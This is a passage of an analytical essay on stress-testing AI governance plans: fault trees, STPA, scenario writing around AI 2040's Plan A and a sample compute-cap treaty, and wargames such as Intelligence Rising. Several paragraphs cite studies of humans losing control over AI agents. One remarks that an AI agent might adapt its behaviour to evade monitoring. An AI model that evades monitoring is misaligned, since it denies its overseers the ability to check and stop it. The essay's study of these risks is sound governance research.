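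Governance has a minor role in that model. Barrett and Baum include review boards for risky research as one possible intervention, and note that a national board might have no authority over projects abroad, which a treaty could address. But they do not work out how a board or treaty would fail, so their fault tree covers only an AI system and the project that builds it. The six conditions are unlikely to be independent. A rushed project would be more likely both to neglect containment and to give its AI unsafe goals, so multiplying six separate estimates would probably understate the risk.

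### STPA: who can stop a run, and what do they know?

STPA rests on the observation that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of brake pedals that broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. A plane's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, the pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. Installing stronger pedals would not have addressed the cause, which was the lack of feedback.

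In the handbook, a control can be anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits, including regulation, courts, insurance and self-interest. The method therefore suits a treaty better than a method designed for valves and pumps would. An STPA has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to those losses in bad enough circumstances. For the sample plan, one loss is an AI system that nobody can control. A hazard that could lead to it is that a training run has passed the cap and nobody with the power to stop it knows. The two states may disagree even at this stage. The leading state will want to list the theft of its chip designs as a loss, while its rival might see the theft as a benefit. It is better to discover such a disagreement before the negotiators draft the inspection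 rules.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands running down and information running up. For the sample plan it would look roughly like this:

- Each state's government instructs its own regulator, and can demand an explanation from the other government.
- The regulator licenses large sites and orders laboratories to stop runs that would pass the cap.
- The laboratories operate the chips and tell the regulator where they are. The regulator passes the list to its government, which declares it to the other state.
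- Inspectors from the other state visit the declared sites and report to their own government.

Clause 1 of the sample plan requires each state to prevent anyone on its territory from exceeding the cap, but the plan never mentions a regulator or any other body that would enforce the cap. The analyst found this missing step just by trying to draw the diagram.

The third step is to consider how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the regulator's order to stop a run.

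| Type | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The order is not given | A run passes the cap and the regulator does nothing |
| Giving the order causes a hazard | The regulator stops a lawful run by mistake, and the laboratory moves its work to an undeclared site |
| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The regulator acts after the run has finished and the laboratory has copied the model |
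| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The regulator lifts the order before anyone has checked the chips, and the run resumes from a saved copy |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe action might happen. One unsafe action is a stop order that comes too late. The regulator can stop a run in time only if it knows how much computation the run has already used. Under the sample plan, laboratories report where their chips are but not how they use them. Inspectors might notice heavy use, but they report to a foreign government, which may then ask for an explanation through diplomatic channels. The regulator is the only body that could halt the run, and it receives no information about the run directly.

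The analyst can also work out how often the regulator would need the missing report. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the cap of 10²⁵ in 2 × 10⁵ seconds, or just over two days. A monthly report would arrive far too late. The plan needs a running total that reaches the regulator at least daily, and inspectors need a way to check it.

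The premortem's story of the withheld report suggested a deadline for passing inspectors' findings to both governments. The STPA shows that a deadline would not be enough, because even a prompt report might reach a government that had not assigned anyone to stop the run.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent in its own research but does not fully trust it. Mylius found technical causes of failure, such as a software bug, and organisational ones, such as a security team without the authority to shut the agent down when research managers object. An earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same situation did not make some of these causes explicit, though it was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them.

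He also addresses the complaint that STPA takes too long. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Fixing those defects at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Analyzing a full-length treaty might take longer, but negotiating one often takes years.

### From technical systems to governance

Most of the published work concerns AI companies and the systems they run. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) selected ten techniques for companies that want to build AI as capable as people, from more than 100 used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They thought fault trees on their own were too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, because the trees reduce political and economic developments to events that either happen or do not, in one-way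 chains. They also left out many techniques designed for hardware reliability, but said companies should reconsider them if safety came to depend on hardware.

Engineers' hazard analysis might work for a compute treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which AI chips would contain mechanisms that help inspectors verify how the chips' owners use them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would suit these mechanisms well because their parts break in ways engineers can test. The analyst could reserve the other methods for the agencies that read the mechanisms' output.

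Koessler and Schuett "encourage" companies to use STPA, which is the mildest of their three grades of endorsement. They suggest starting with bow tie analysis, a simpler diagram with an event's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the measures against each in between. They also report that specialists dispute whether STPA finds more causes than older methods or only different ones. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that FMEA and STPA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes, which is a reason to use both if a planner has the resources.

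*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) provides a framework for applying STPA to loss of control over AI. It covers organisational as well as technical causes, but does not analyse a particular law or agreement. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues came closest to a hazard analysis of AI governance in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They examined whether people at an AI company could still check, reverse or stop what AI agents do to the company's own code and infrastructure. They chose not to use fault trees or FMEA because both look for parts that fail, whereas people may lose control gradually without any single part failing.

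Part of their study used system-theoretic early concept analysis, a relative of STPA that engineers apply to a written description of a system that may not exist yet. The researchers combined published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and enacted regulation to describe a generic developer. They then checked who performs each safety task and what information that person receives, and recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

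The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but vague about who was in charge. For four tasks, they named nobody:

- keeping the rules on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting the AI;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also gave someone the power to expand an AI's use before an audit was complete, but gave nobody the power to reduce it. Similarly, Clause 4 of the sample plan allows a state to stop selling chips but does not specify who decides when sales resume.

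A planner can act on these findings, but they concern only what is in the documents. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned all four tasks internally without telling anyone. Because they combined several companies' documents, the results don't show that any one company has a particular gap. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that other analysts working from the same sources would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Nobody has tested that by comparing two teams' analyses, as Shebl and colleagues did for FMEA.

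The study also examined how safeguards weaken through ordinary use. One group in the company sets the rules for the software engineers, the AI agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring system. Over several months, pressure to work faster could lead that group to grant more exceptions, drop alerts that rarely find anything and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision might be reasonable, but all the safeguards would weaken together. This resembles the crisis in the fault tree, except that it happens slowly and nobody notices it. The study had no operating data from a company, so it could show only that such a drift is possible.

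De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a governance arrangement already in use. A Dutch city publishes a register of the algorithms it uses, including a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The researchers asked city staff, municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations to map the system, and based an STPA on their maps. The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including that people might have no way to contest a wrong decision.

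The study had only eight participants and did not check whether the hazards had led to harm. But de Troya and colleagues point out that safety analysts usually consult only insiders, who may not know what happens to people after a decision. For an AI treaty, the equivalent would be to consult a laboratory's compliance staff and an official from a third country that hosts data centres, as well as the negotiators.

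None of these studies analyses a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests, as future work, red-team exercises in which researchers would work out how a state might hide an unauthorised training run or data centre. An analyst could already begin a hazard analysis of MIRI's fifteen-article draft, because the tools exist and the draft names enough institutions and duties.

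### Political actors adapt

Fault-tree probabilities are less reliable for a government that wants to cheat than for a worn valve, because the government can choose to act when and where it is least likely to be caught. The 0.3 for non-detection might be correct for an average hidden site, but a state would hide its chips at sites that are harder to find. If those sites had a 0.6 chance of escaping detection, the total would rise from 0.116 to 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.152, even though the inspectors were as good as before.

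Adaptation can also work in the planners' favour. If better inspections halved the chance of non-detection and also persuaded half of the would-be cheats not to try, the total would be 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4) = 0.049. With the probability of hidden chips fixed at 0.2, the same improvement in detection reduced the total only to 0.098. A fault tree with fixed probabilities leaves out deterrence, which is much of the reason for having inspectors.

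Nor does anyone have a failure rate for treaties like the ones engineers have for pumps. Iraq's concealed nuclear programme was the clearest failure of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the programme's discovery seems to have strongly motivated the Additional Protocols, which gave inspectors wider powers. A failure rate calculated from the years before that reform would not apply to later years, or to an AI treaty, which would have different rules.

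The analysts mostly agree that the numerical estimates are weak. Jackson and colleagues write that classical probabilistic methods assume people can identify in advance how a system might fail, so they fit AI poorly unless heavily adapted. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity because estimates made from public documents would look more solid than they are.

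Proponents reply that a hazard analysis is useful even without numerical estimates. Mylius argues that where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, structured expert judgement may be the best method available. Barrett and Baum say that even an unquantified diagram helps people communicate, see where the main uncertainties lie and decide which early events to monitor. In an STPA, the analyst needs to know whether anyone could stop the run if a government cheated, but not how often a government would cheat.

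This is a good defence of the diagrams, and it holds for most of the findings above. The missing regulator and the missing daily total are faults in the sample plan however likely cheating is. But the defence does not help a planner who wants to know whether the whole agreement is safe enough to sign. Somebody would have to estimate probabilities for that, and those estimates would be as subjective as the *AI 2040* planner's 50 per cent chance that the slowdown breaks down.

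The diagrams are also limited when an opponent is trying to defeat them. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their analysis of gradual drift assumes people are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an AI agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. A state evading monitoring would violate it too. If the sample plan adds a rule that laboratories must report their daily computation total, a state that wants to cheat will try to falsify the total, and the analyst has to repeat the four steps with the new rule in the diagram.

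## What does writing a plan out as a detailed scenario reveal?

A scenario follows, in order, how states adapt to a plan's rules. The writer assumes that governments adopt the plan, then works out what each of them does next, how the companies respond and what situation results. If the plan doesn't address that situation, the writer has found a fault. A hazard analysis describes an agreement at only one moment, so the analyst has to start again each time a state adapts to a new rule.

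The term "scenario scrutiny" comes from the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025. A proposal passes if somebody can write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and that a televised insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy without changing either country's incentives. The writer can still include actors who behave against their interests, as long as the writer gives the reason.

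### Weaknesses a story can expose

Writing a plan out as a scenario can reveal that it has very little content. Someone who supports "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, may try to write the story and find they don't know who would build what. Writers at the AI Futures Project call phrases that sound good but lack this kind of detail "applause lights."

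Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining workers displaced by AGI, for example, is modeled on how governments responded to earlier waves of automation. If a scenario has AI take over all office work and the displaced staff retrain for manual jobs, the writer has to decide how long it will take the same AI to solve robotics and do those jobs too.

A slogan can also hide consequences that nobody has thought through. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the winner would do in the year before China caught up. "Win the race" doesn't specify whether the winner would sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth.

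Treaty proposals tend to rest on optimistic assumptions about incentives. Their designers may forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of an agreement. Once a plan is written as a story, a critic can also test it with "what if" questions, such as what happens if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry.

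A policy may also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the project's earlier forecast, an American company speeds up its research fiftyfold with an AI it isn't sure it can trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Making developers legally liable for harm might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little about the choice the company now faces. A supporter of liability could reply that it is meant to address malicious use, or is only one part of a package. The project accepts both replies, but suggests that the supporter write a story in which liability does matter and then ask how far the story had to depart from the expected future.

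The project also lists inconsistency between different parts of a plan, and its example comes from the writing of *AI 2040*.

Passing the test doesn't make a plan good. The project compares a written scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which isn't enough to win the contract. It argues that even a one-page story is better than none.

### The sample plan with dates

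A one-page scenario is enough to reveal new faults in the sample plan. Suppose the two states sign it in March and it takes effect nine months later, when both legislatures have approved it. The developers know in March that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is coming, and one of them immediately starts a single run on 100,000 H100s. At half their rated speed, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations by December, more than a hundred times the cap. The run is legal because it ends before clause 1 applies.

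The other state's best developer has a tenth as many chips and does the same, so its model gets a tenth of the computation. From December, clause 1 forbids it from closing the gap. Its government had expected the agreement to stop it losing ground, but finds that the agreement has made its rival's large lead permanent, whether that rival is the United States or China. It would like to leave, but clause 4 lets a state do so only after discovering a breach, so the government now has a motive to allege one.

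The plan therefore needs a cap that applies from the day of the announcement, a rule for models that already exceed the cap, and an ordinary way to withdraw. A clause-by-clause table could easily miss the need for the first because it doesn't show when events happen, and the rush to train occurs between the announcement and the date the cap takes effect, without any clause failing.

### What the story changed in *AI 2040*

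*AI 2040* originally called for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers. It then became clear that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology did not exist. The plan now includes an earlier crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to develop covid vaccines. This discovery also changed what the paper recommends that governments do now.

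This is the best evidence that the method works, although it is the authors' own account and they might have noticed the problem some other way. It is less clear whether the repair is good enough. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Adding a crash programme makes the scenario consistent, but it doesn't show that engineers could finish in time.

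The AI Futures Project presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and what follows as a prediction. It also says that so few others test their plans this way because people who scrutinise their own favourite policy may find something embarrassing, and scrutinising a rival's is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

### How far could a covert project get?

One branch of *AI 2040* follows a secret Chinese AI project, and a supplement estimates how much compute such a project could obtain. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently and that an equally competent Chinese effort to divert chips begins a year before the deal. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the secret project would have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) when the deal began, without the United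 States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median of roughly 0.5 per cent.

The median percentage is small, but a commenter puts it at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. One of the planners replied that this figure doesn't account for detection. Running at half their rated speed, that many chips would exceed the sample plan's cap in less than four hours.

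The planners are relatively relaxed about covert projects because the legal projects would have far more compute. In the branch about cheating, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those do AI research and development, so open research has about 200 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that cutting research compute tenfold slows AI-driven progress sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a 200-fold disadvantage would make progress about 60 times slower. The ends of the interval give about 18 and 120 times, so the result depends heavily on an estimate that the planners want studied further.

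A covert project could also copy from the legal ones, and Plan A makes this easier by requiring developers to publish their algorithms. One of the planners assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If 67 per cent of the first half leaks and 10 per cent of the second, covert projects can use

0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.385,

or about 38 per cent of the total. (The planner's table labels the 67 per cent as "defended", but the total only works if it is the share that leaks.) This is why legal developers in the story become more capable mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can guard, while regulators hold back progress in algorithms.

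To win, the covert project must stay hidden and progress fast enough. The scenario puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China would gain anyway because the deal slows America down. That is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because China would get the same slowdown by complying and might lose it if caught cheating.

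The scenario's conclusion doesn't follow either. With a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is still worthwhile for a government that considers the gain from victory more than nine times as large as the loss from failure. A government that expects superintelligence to decide who runs the world might well value victory that highly. Answering the equilibrium question here requires an estimate of what each side wants, which can't come from a model of chip diversion.

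### How likely do the planners think the plan is?

Friedman reports that *AI 2040*'s individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) repeats that range and adds that the authors consider Plan D, the race to superintelligence, the most likely path, at 25 to 50 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox, in a video about the plan, give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser definition may explain the higher figures. Because the 3 to 15 per cent range combines personal judgements, its width mostly shows how much the authors disagree.

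The other headline estimate is a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. It comes from the supplement on how the deal could decline, and the planner rounds it to 50 per cent. The estimate is too rough for that difference to matter much. A natural starting point would be how often past international agreements have broken down, and the AI Futures Project wants somebody to look into those base rates "more seriously", as well as into how Plan A differs from earlier agreements, including that it is a much bigger deal.

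The 48 per cent estimate is conditional on the deal being made. Together, the two estimates imply that the chance that a deal is made and survives ten years intact is between 0.03 × 0.52 and 0.15 × 0.52, or about 2 to 8 per cent.

A 48 per cent risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.3 per cent a year, since 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. At that rate, the 20-year moratorium ControlAI wants would have a 27 per cent chance of survival (0.52²). Its agreement would have different terms, so the annual risk might be lower, but a red team should ask ControlAI why it would be. One of the *AI 2040* planners prefers Plan A, which lets AI systems do safety research during the slowdown, to a complete halt, partly because a halt may not last long enough to be useful.

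### Can a stress test assume its own politics?

Friedman objects that a scenario doesn't really test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain both sides would accept. The plan offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman also objects to the FAQ's suggestion that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand the stakes. They might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

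The scenario stipulates that America makes only good choices while everyone else follows their incentives, as Scott Alexander openly explains on Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that assuming governments adopt the plan is a way to find out what would happen if they carried it out, because ambitious plans often fail when examined this way. Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the political objection itself, arguing that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them, and that in January 2020 almost nobody would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in government payments.

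It is reasonable to assume the plan is adopted when testing whether it would work, since no test can examine everything at once. A premortem similarly assumes failure. Mowshowitz's examples show that politics can change quickly, but not that it would change in the direction this plan needs.

The assumption causes more trouble later in the story. How long an agreement lasts depends partly on why governments signed it. In *AI 2040*, the American government that signs is alarmed, well advised and willing to compel its own companies. A president who signed during a crisis, against the wishes of Congress, would find the deal much harder to maintain, and the next president might drop it. The planners could test this by rewriting the story with the same agreement and a reluctant government. They admit they know much more about AI than about its politics, and have asked for outside research on how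 the Chinese Communist Party would regard such a deal.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique Plan A while the team was writing it, made a related criticism in *Selective Optimism*. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had the same difficulty. He sees no good solution, because any story must choose one path, and he thinks having no story would be far worse.

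A supplement helps only the readers who open it, and the mixture also affects the planners' estimates. One planner gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, as in the scenario, compared with 50 per cent for a simple slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps and 20 per cent for no slowdown. Much of the 95 per cent depends on the assumption that governments carry out the plan well. A minister deciding whether to attempt Plan A needs to know the chance of a good outcome if governments try it and make the usual mistakes. Rodriguez and Cox are already much less optimistic, putting the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A.

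### Why detail persuades

Every detail makes a story less likely. Suppose a story about the sample plan has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Five more such steps reduce it to 21 per cent. An extra step can never make the story more likely, because the chance of two things both happening can't exceed the chance of either one.

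People often judge an event more likely when it is described in more detail. "The agreement collapses within five years" may sound less likely than "a new president takes office, learns that inspectors have copied chip designs, and the agreement collapses within five years", even though the second can't happen without the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The detail supplies a cause, which makes the collapse easier to picture, and people tend to rate events they can easily picture as more probable. The AI Futures Project mentions this tendency, called the simulation heuristic, as a risk of its own method. It probably affects a scenario's writers most, since they have spent months picturing it.

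They admit several other costs:

- Readers get caught up in specifics, because a story doesn't show which details matter or how sure the writer is of each. It would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI.
- Writers become more confident even though they have glossed over the parts that still confuse them.
- Everyone anchors on one future. The project considers this perhaps the biggest risk, since even a best guess may not be very likely.
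- Officials have little time to read. According to TIMEWELL, the team published a one-page policy summary in September 2026.

Footnotes and outside reviewers help with the first two. The project has also started to identify which details the plan depends on. In the scenario, the two sides become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of trained models, and AI development resumes. The project says the date could slip without harm because the pause would last longer. But the plan depends to some extent on the two sides eventually agreeing about whether such theft is possible.

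That distinction also answers a common complaint. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that too many improbable things had to go right in Plan A, but later decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz adds that whatever happens will include many improbable events. Both points are fair as a defence of the scenario, but the plan still has to work in all the other scenarios, with different dates and people.

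### Testing a plan in several futures

Scenario planners start by describing several futures that differ in important ways, then see how a policy does in each. Scenario scrutiny instead follows one plan through one future in depth. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds five core scenarios on two variables and gives them ten endings. In one scenario, AI systems keep making basic errors and lose track of long tasks. Companies take years to adopt them, and investors stop funding ever-larger training facilities.

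The sample plan does very differently in that future than in one where AI progress speeds up.

| Part of the sample plan | AI progress stalls | AI progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, the cap | Prevents useful work and little danger | Better algorithms produce dangerous models below the cap |
| Clause 2, declarations | Cheap, though few people read the lists | Give warning of a build-up |
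| Clause 3, inspections | Governments stop paying for them | Work only if trained inspectors already exist |
| Clause 4, penalties | Rarely needed | Take effect after a run has finished |

Declarations are useful in both futures, so the two states might start with them. The fixed cap is too loose if progress is fast and too strict if it stalls, which suggests that the agreement needs a procedure for changing the cap. A writer who considered only the fast future might simply lower it, which would do even more harm if progress stalled.

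Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to *AI 2040*. He would oppose the plan if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards it if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he favours work that is useful either way, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make both camps more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have ignored many earlier red lines. He thinks the defensive work is worth doing but would not be enough if superintelligence arrived.

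His last point identifies a weakness of testing across futures, because a measure can be acceptable in every column of the table and still be far too weak in the one where the danger is greatest. The result also depends on who chooses the columns. The Centre for Future Generations cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology governance has no standard framework and is often shaped by practical needs. Two teams could therefore easily pick different futures and recommend different policies.

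The AI Futures Project has asked for full scenarios of four rivals to Plan A: an indefinite halt, regulation that starts at home, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. It has also asked for versions of Plan A with one assumption changed. In one version, regulators would limit compute instead of algorithms, which would leave fewer idle chips available for a race if the deal collapsed. The project says that nobody has publicly worked through any of the rivals in nearly as much depth as Plan A. For now, a reader comparing them will find more faults in Plan A, partly because it contains many more details that could be wrong.

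## What have wargames of AI strategy found?

The writer of a scenario decides what every government and company in it does. In a wargame, different people make those decisions, usually without knowing what the others intend, so they can do things a plan's designers never thought of. Since 2018, several groups have run games about the arrival of very capable AI. Most explore races or crises, and few test a written plan.

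### How a game is built

The designer first chooses the roles. A game about the sample plan might have five teams: the leading state, the trailing state, the leading state's largest developer, the trailing state's inspectors, and a third country that rents out data centres. Each team receives a private brief on its goals and knowledge. The developer's brief might mention a site with 990 advanced chips, which is too few for clause 2 to require a declaration.

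Play then moves in turns, each representing a fixed period such as three months. The teams negotiate, and each commits to its actions before seeing what the others have chosen. An umpire decides the results of their actions and tells each team only what it would know in reality. The umpire can also add an inject, which is an event that no player caused, such as a newspaper report about unexplained electricity use. Afterwards, everyone discusses what they did and why. Without this debrief, the planners might not learn what fear led the trailing state to leave the agreement.

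*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three game formats. A decision game takes an hour or two. Players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning, and their choices usually have no consequences. In a tabletop exercise, the consequences of players' choices carry over into the next turn. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Nearly all the AI games described below are tabletop exercises.

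Games also differ in purpose. A game that explores a race starts with rivals and a situation and lets the players do almost anything. If they abandon the sample plan in the first turn, the planners learn about the players' attitudes but not about the plan's clauses. To test whether the plan can be carried out, the designer would start with the agreement in force, assign someone to every duty in it, and record each point at which a player wanted to comply and couldn't.

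Suppose the inspectors report that a declared site is running unusually hot, and the leading state replies that the site is running weather forecasts. In a race game, the umpire might rule that a breach has occurred, but in a test of the plan, the umpire should let the two states settle the matter using clauses 3 and 4, which give them very little help. A second run could add a player with secret instructions to cheat. It makes sense to run the game without a cheater first, because an agreement that breaks down among players who want it to work has faults that better inspections won't fix.

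### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from a free-form role-play. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions in its own words, then divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", and can keep either choice secret. A facilitator resolves all the actions together, using dice and each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

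The tree leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours of play. Their findings come from their own recollections rather than coded recordings, and they had filled in a form after only 17 of the games. For the study, a colleague who had not run any games gave the facilitators their own old forms, asked each to list lessons separately, and then led a session in which the three grouped their answers.

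Theft of trained models or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in the games. Governments did it most, but companies did it too. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc with more cyber power could steal its rival's work in the final turn. This frequently surprised the players who had been winning.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and when one did, usually at least one party defected. Governments often began negotiating only when the race was nearly over, and under that pressure they rarely found terms that suited both sides. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that states with opposing systems of government will keep their autonomy whoever wins the race. The sample plan has no such guarantee, so its trailing state would have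 to trust a leading state with a decisive advantage to leave it alone.

Government teams mostly reacted to the previous problem. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating large parts of the workforce. Teams that acted firmly on safety early sometimes turned to other goals afterwards. The facilitator settled American elections by dice every two turns, and these took up much of the US team's attention. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

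In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. The attacks included cyber operations and military strikes, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for compute was the main reason China moved against Taiwan. Losing Taiwan's chips slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. The facilitators say they worry much more about a war over AI now than they did when they began.

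*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. In these games, the leader often made such a bid and the runner-up attacked. The games predate the strategy and did not test it, but its designers should explain why real governments would be more cautious than the players.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no company team about to deploy transformative AI ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to wait in almost every game. Many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk and had spent the game telling governments how important safety was. Games in which players paused development before reaching transformative AI often ended well. A plan that sets an early stopping point, as the sample plan's cap does, therefore looks more promising than one that relies on a developer to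 hold back just before deployment.

### How the rules shape the findings

Some of these results follow partly from the game's rules. The facilitators say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act first, and they limited every team to two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce. Governments will usually look slow under those rules, so the game is weak evidence that real governments are slow, though they may well be.

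Something similar applies to agreements. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicate how easy defection would be. This prompts players to consider cheating even if they hadn't thought of it. It is a fair way to model temptation, but it probably produces more defections than a game in which players have to think of cheating themselves and use an action to do it.

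The format may also partly explain the timing of the attacks, since players who know the session is about to end lose little by starting a war. It may also discourage teams from waiting to deploy. A real company that delays for six months still exists afterwards and may still win, but a team that delays in the last turn gains nothing from it.

The results may also reflect who played. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where people are unusually concerned about AI risk. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Chinese teams were generally steadier than American ones and at least as careful about safety, but this may show how people worried about AI think a sensible state would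 behave, and it is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act. The finding about Republican presidents has the same weakness, since even American players had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They shared lessons between games, so their judgements are not independent. They want other teams to build their own games and compare results.

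### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are much shorter. In its Day After AGI series, ten to sixteen people spend two hours as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players get a briefing, debate what to recommend, and then get a second briefing, in which the situation has usually worsened.

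*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

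Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Almost everything depended on two technical claims, China's timetable and the company's announcement, and the players concluded that the government needed a much better way to check such claims. The results are useful to anyone drafting a treaty because they show that an official's recommendation would change most with their belief about whether being first gives a lasting advantage.

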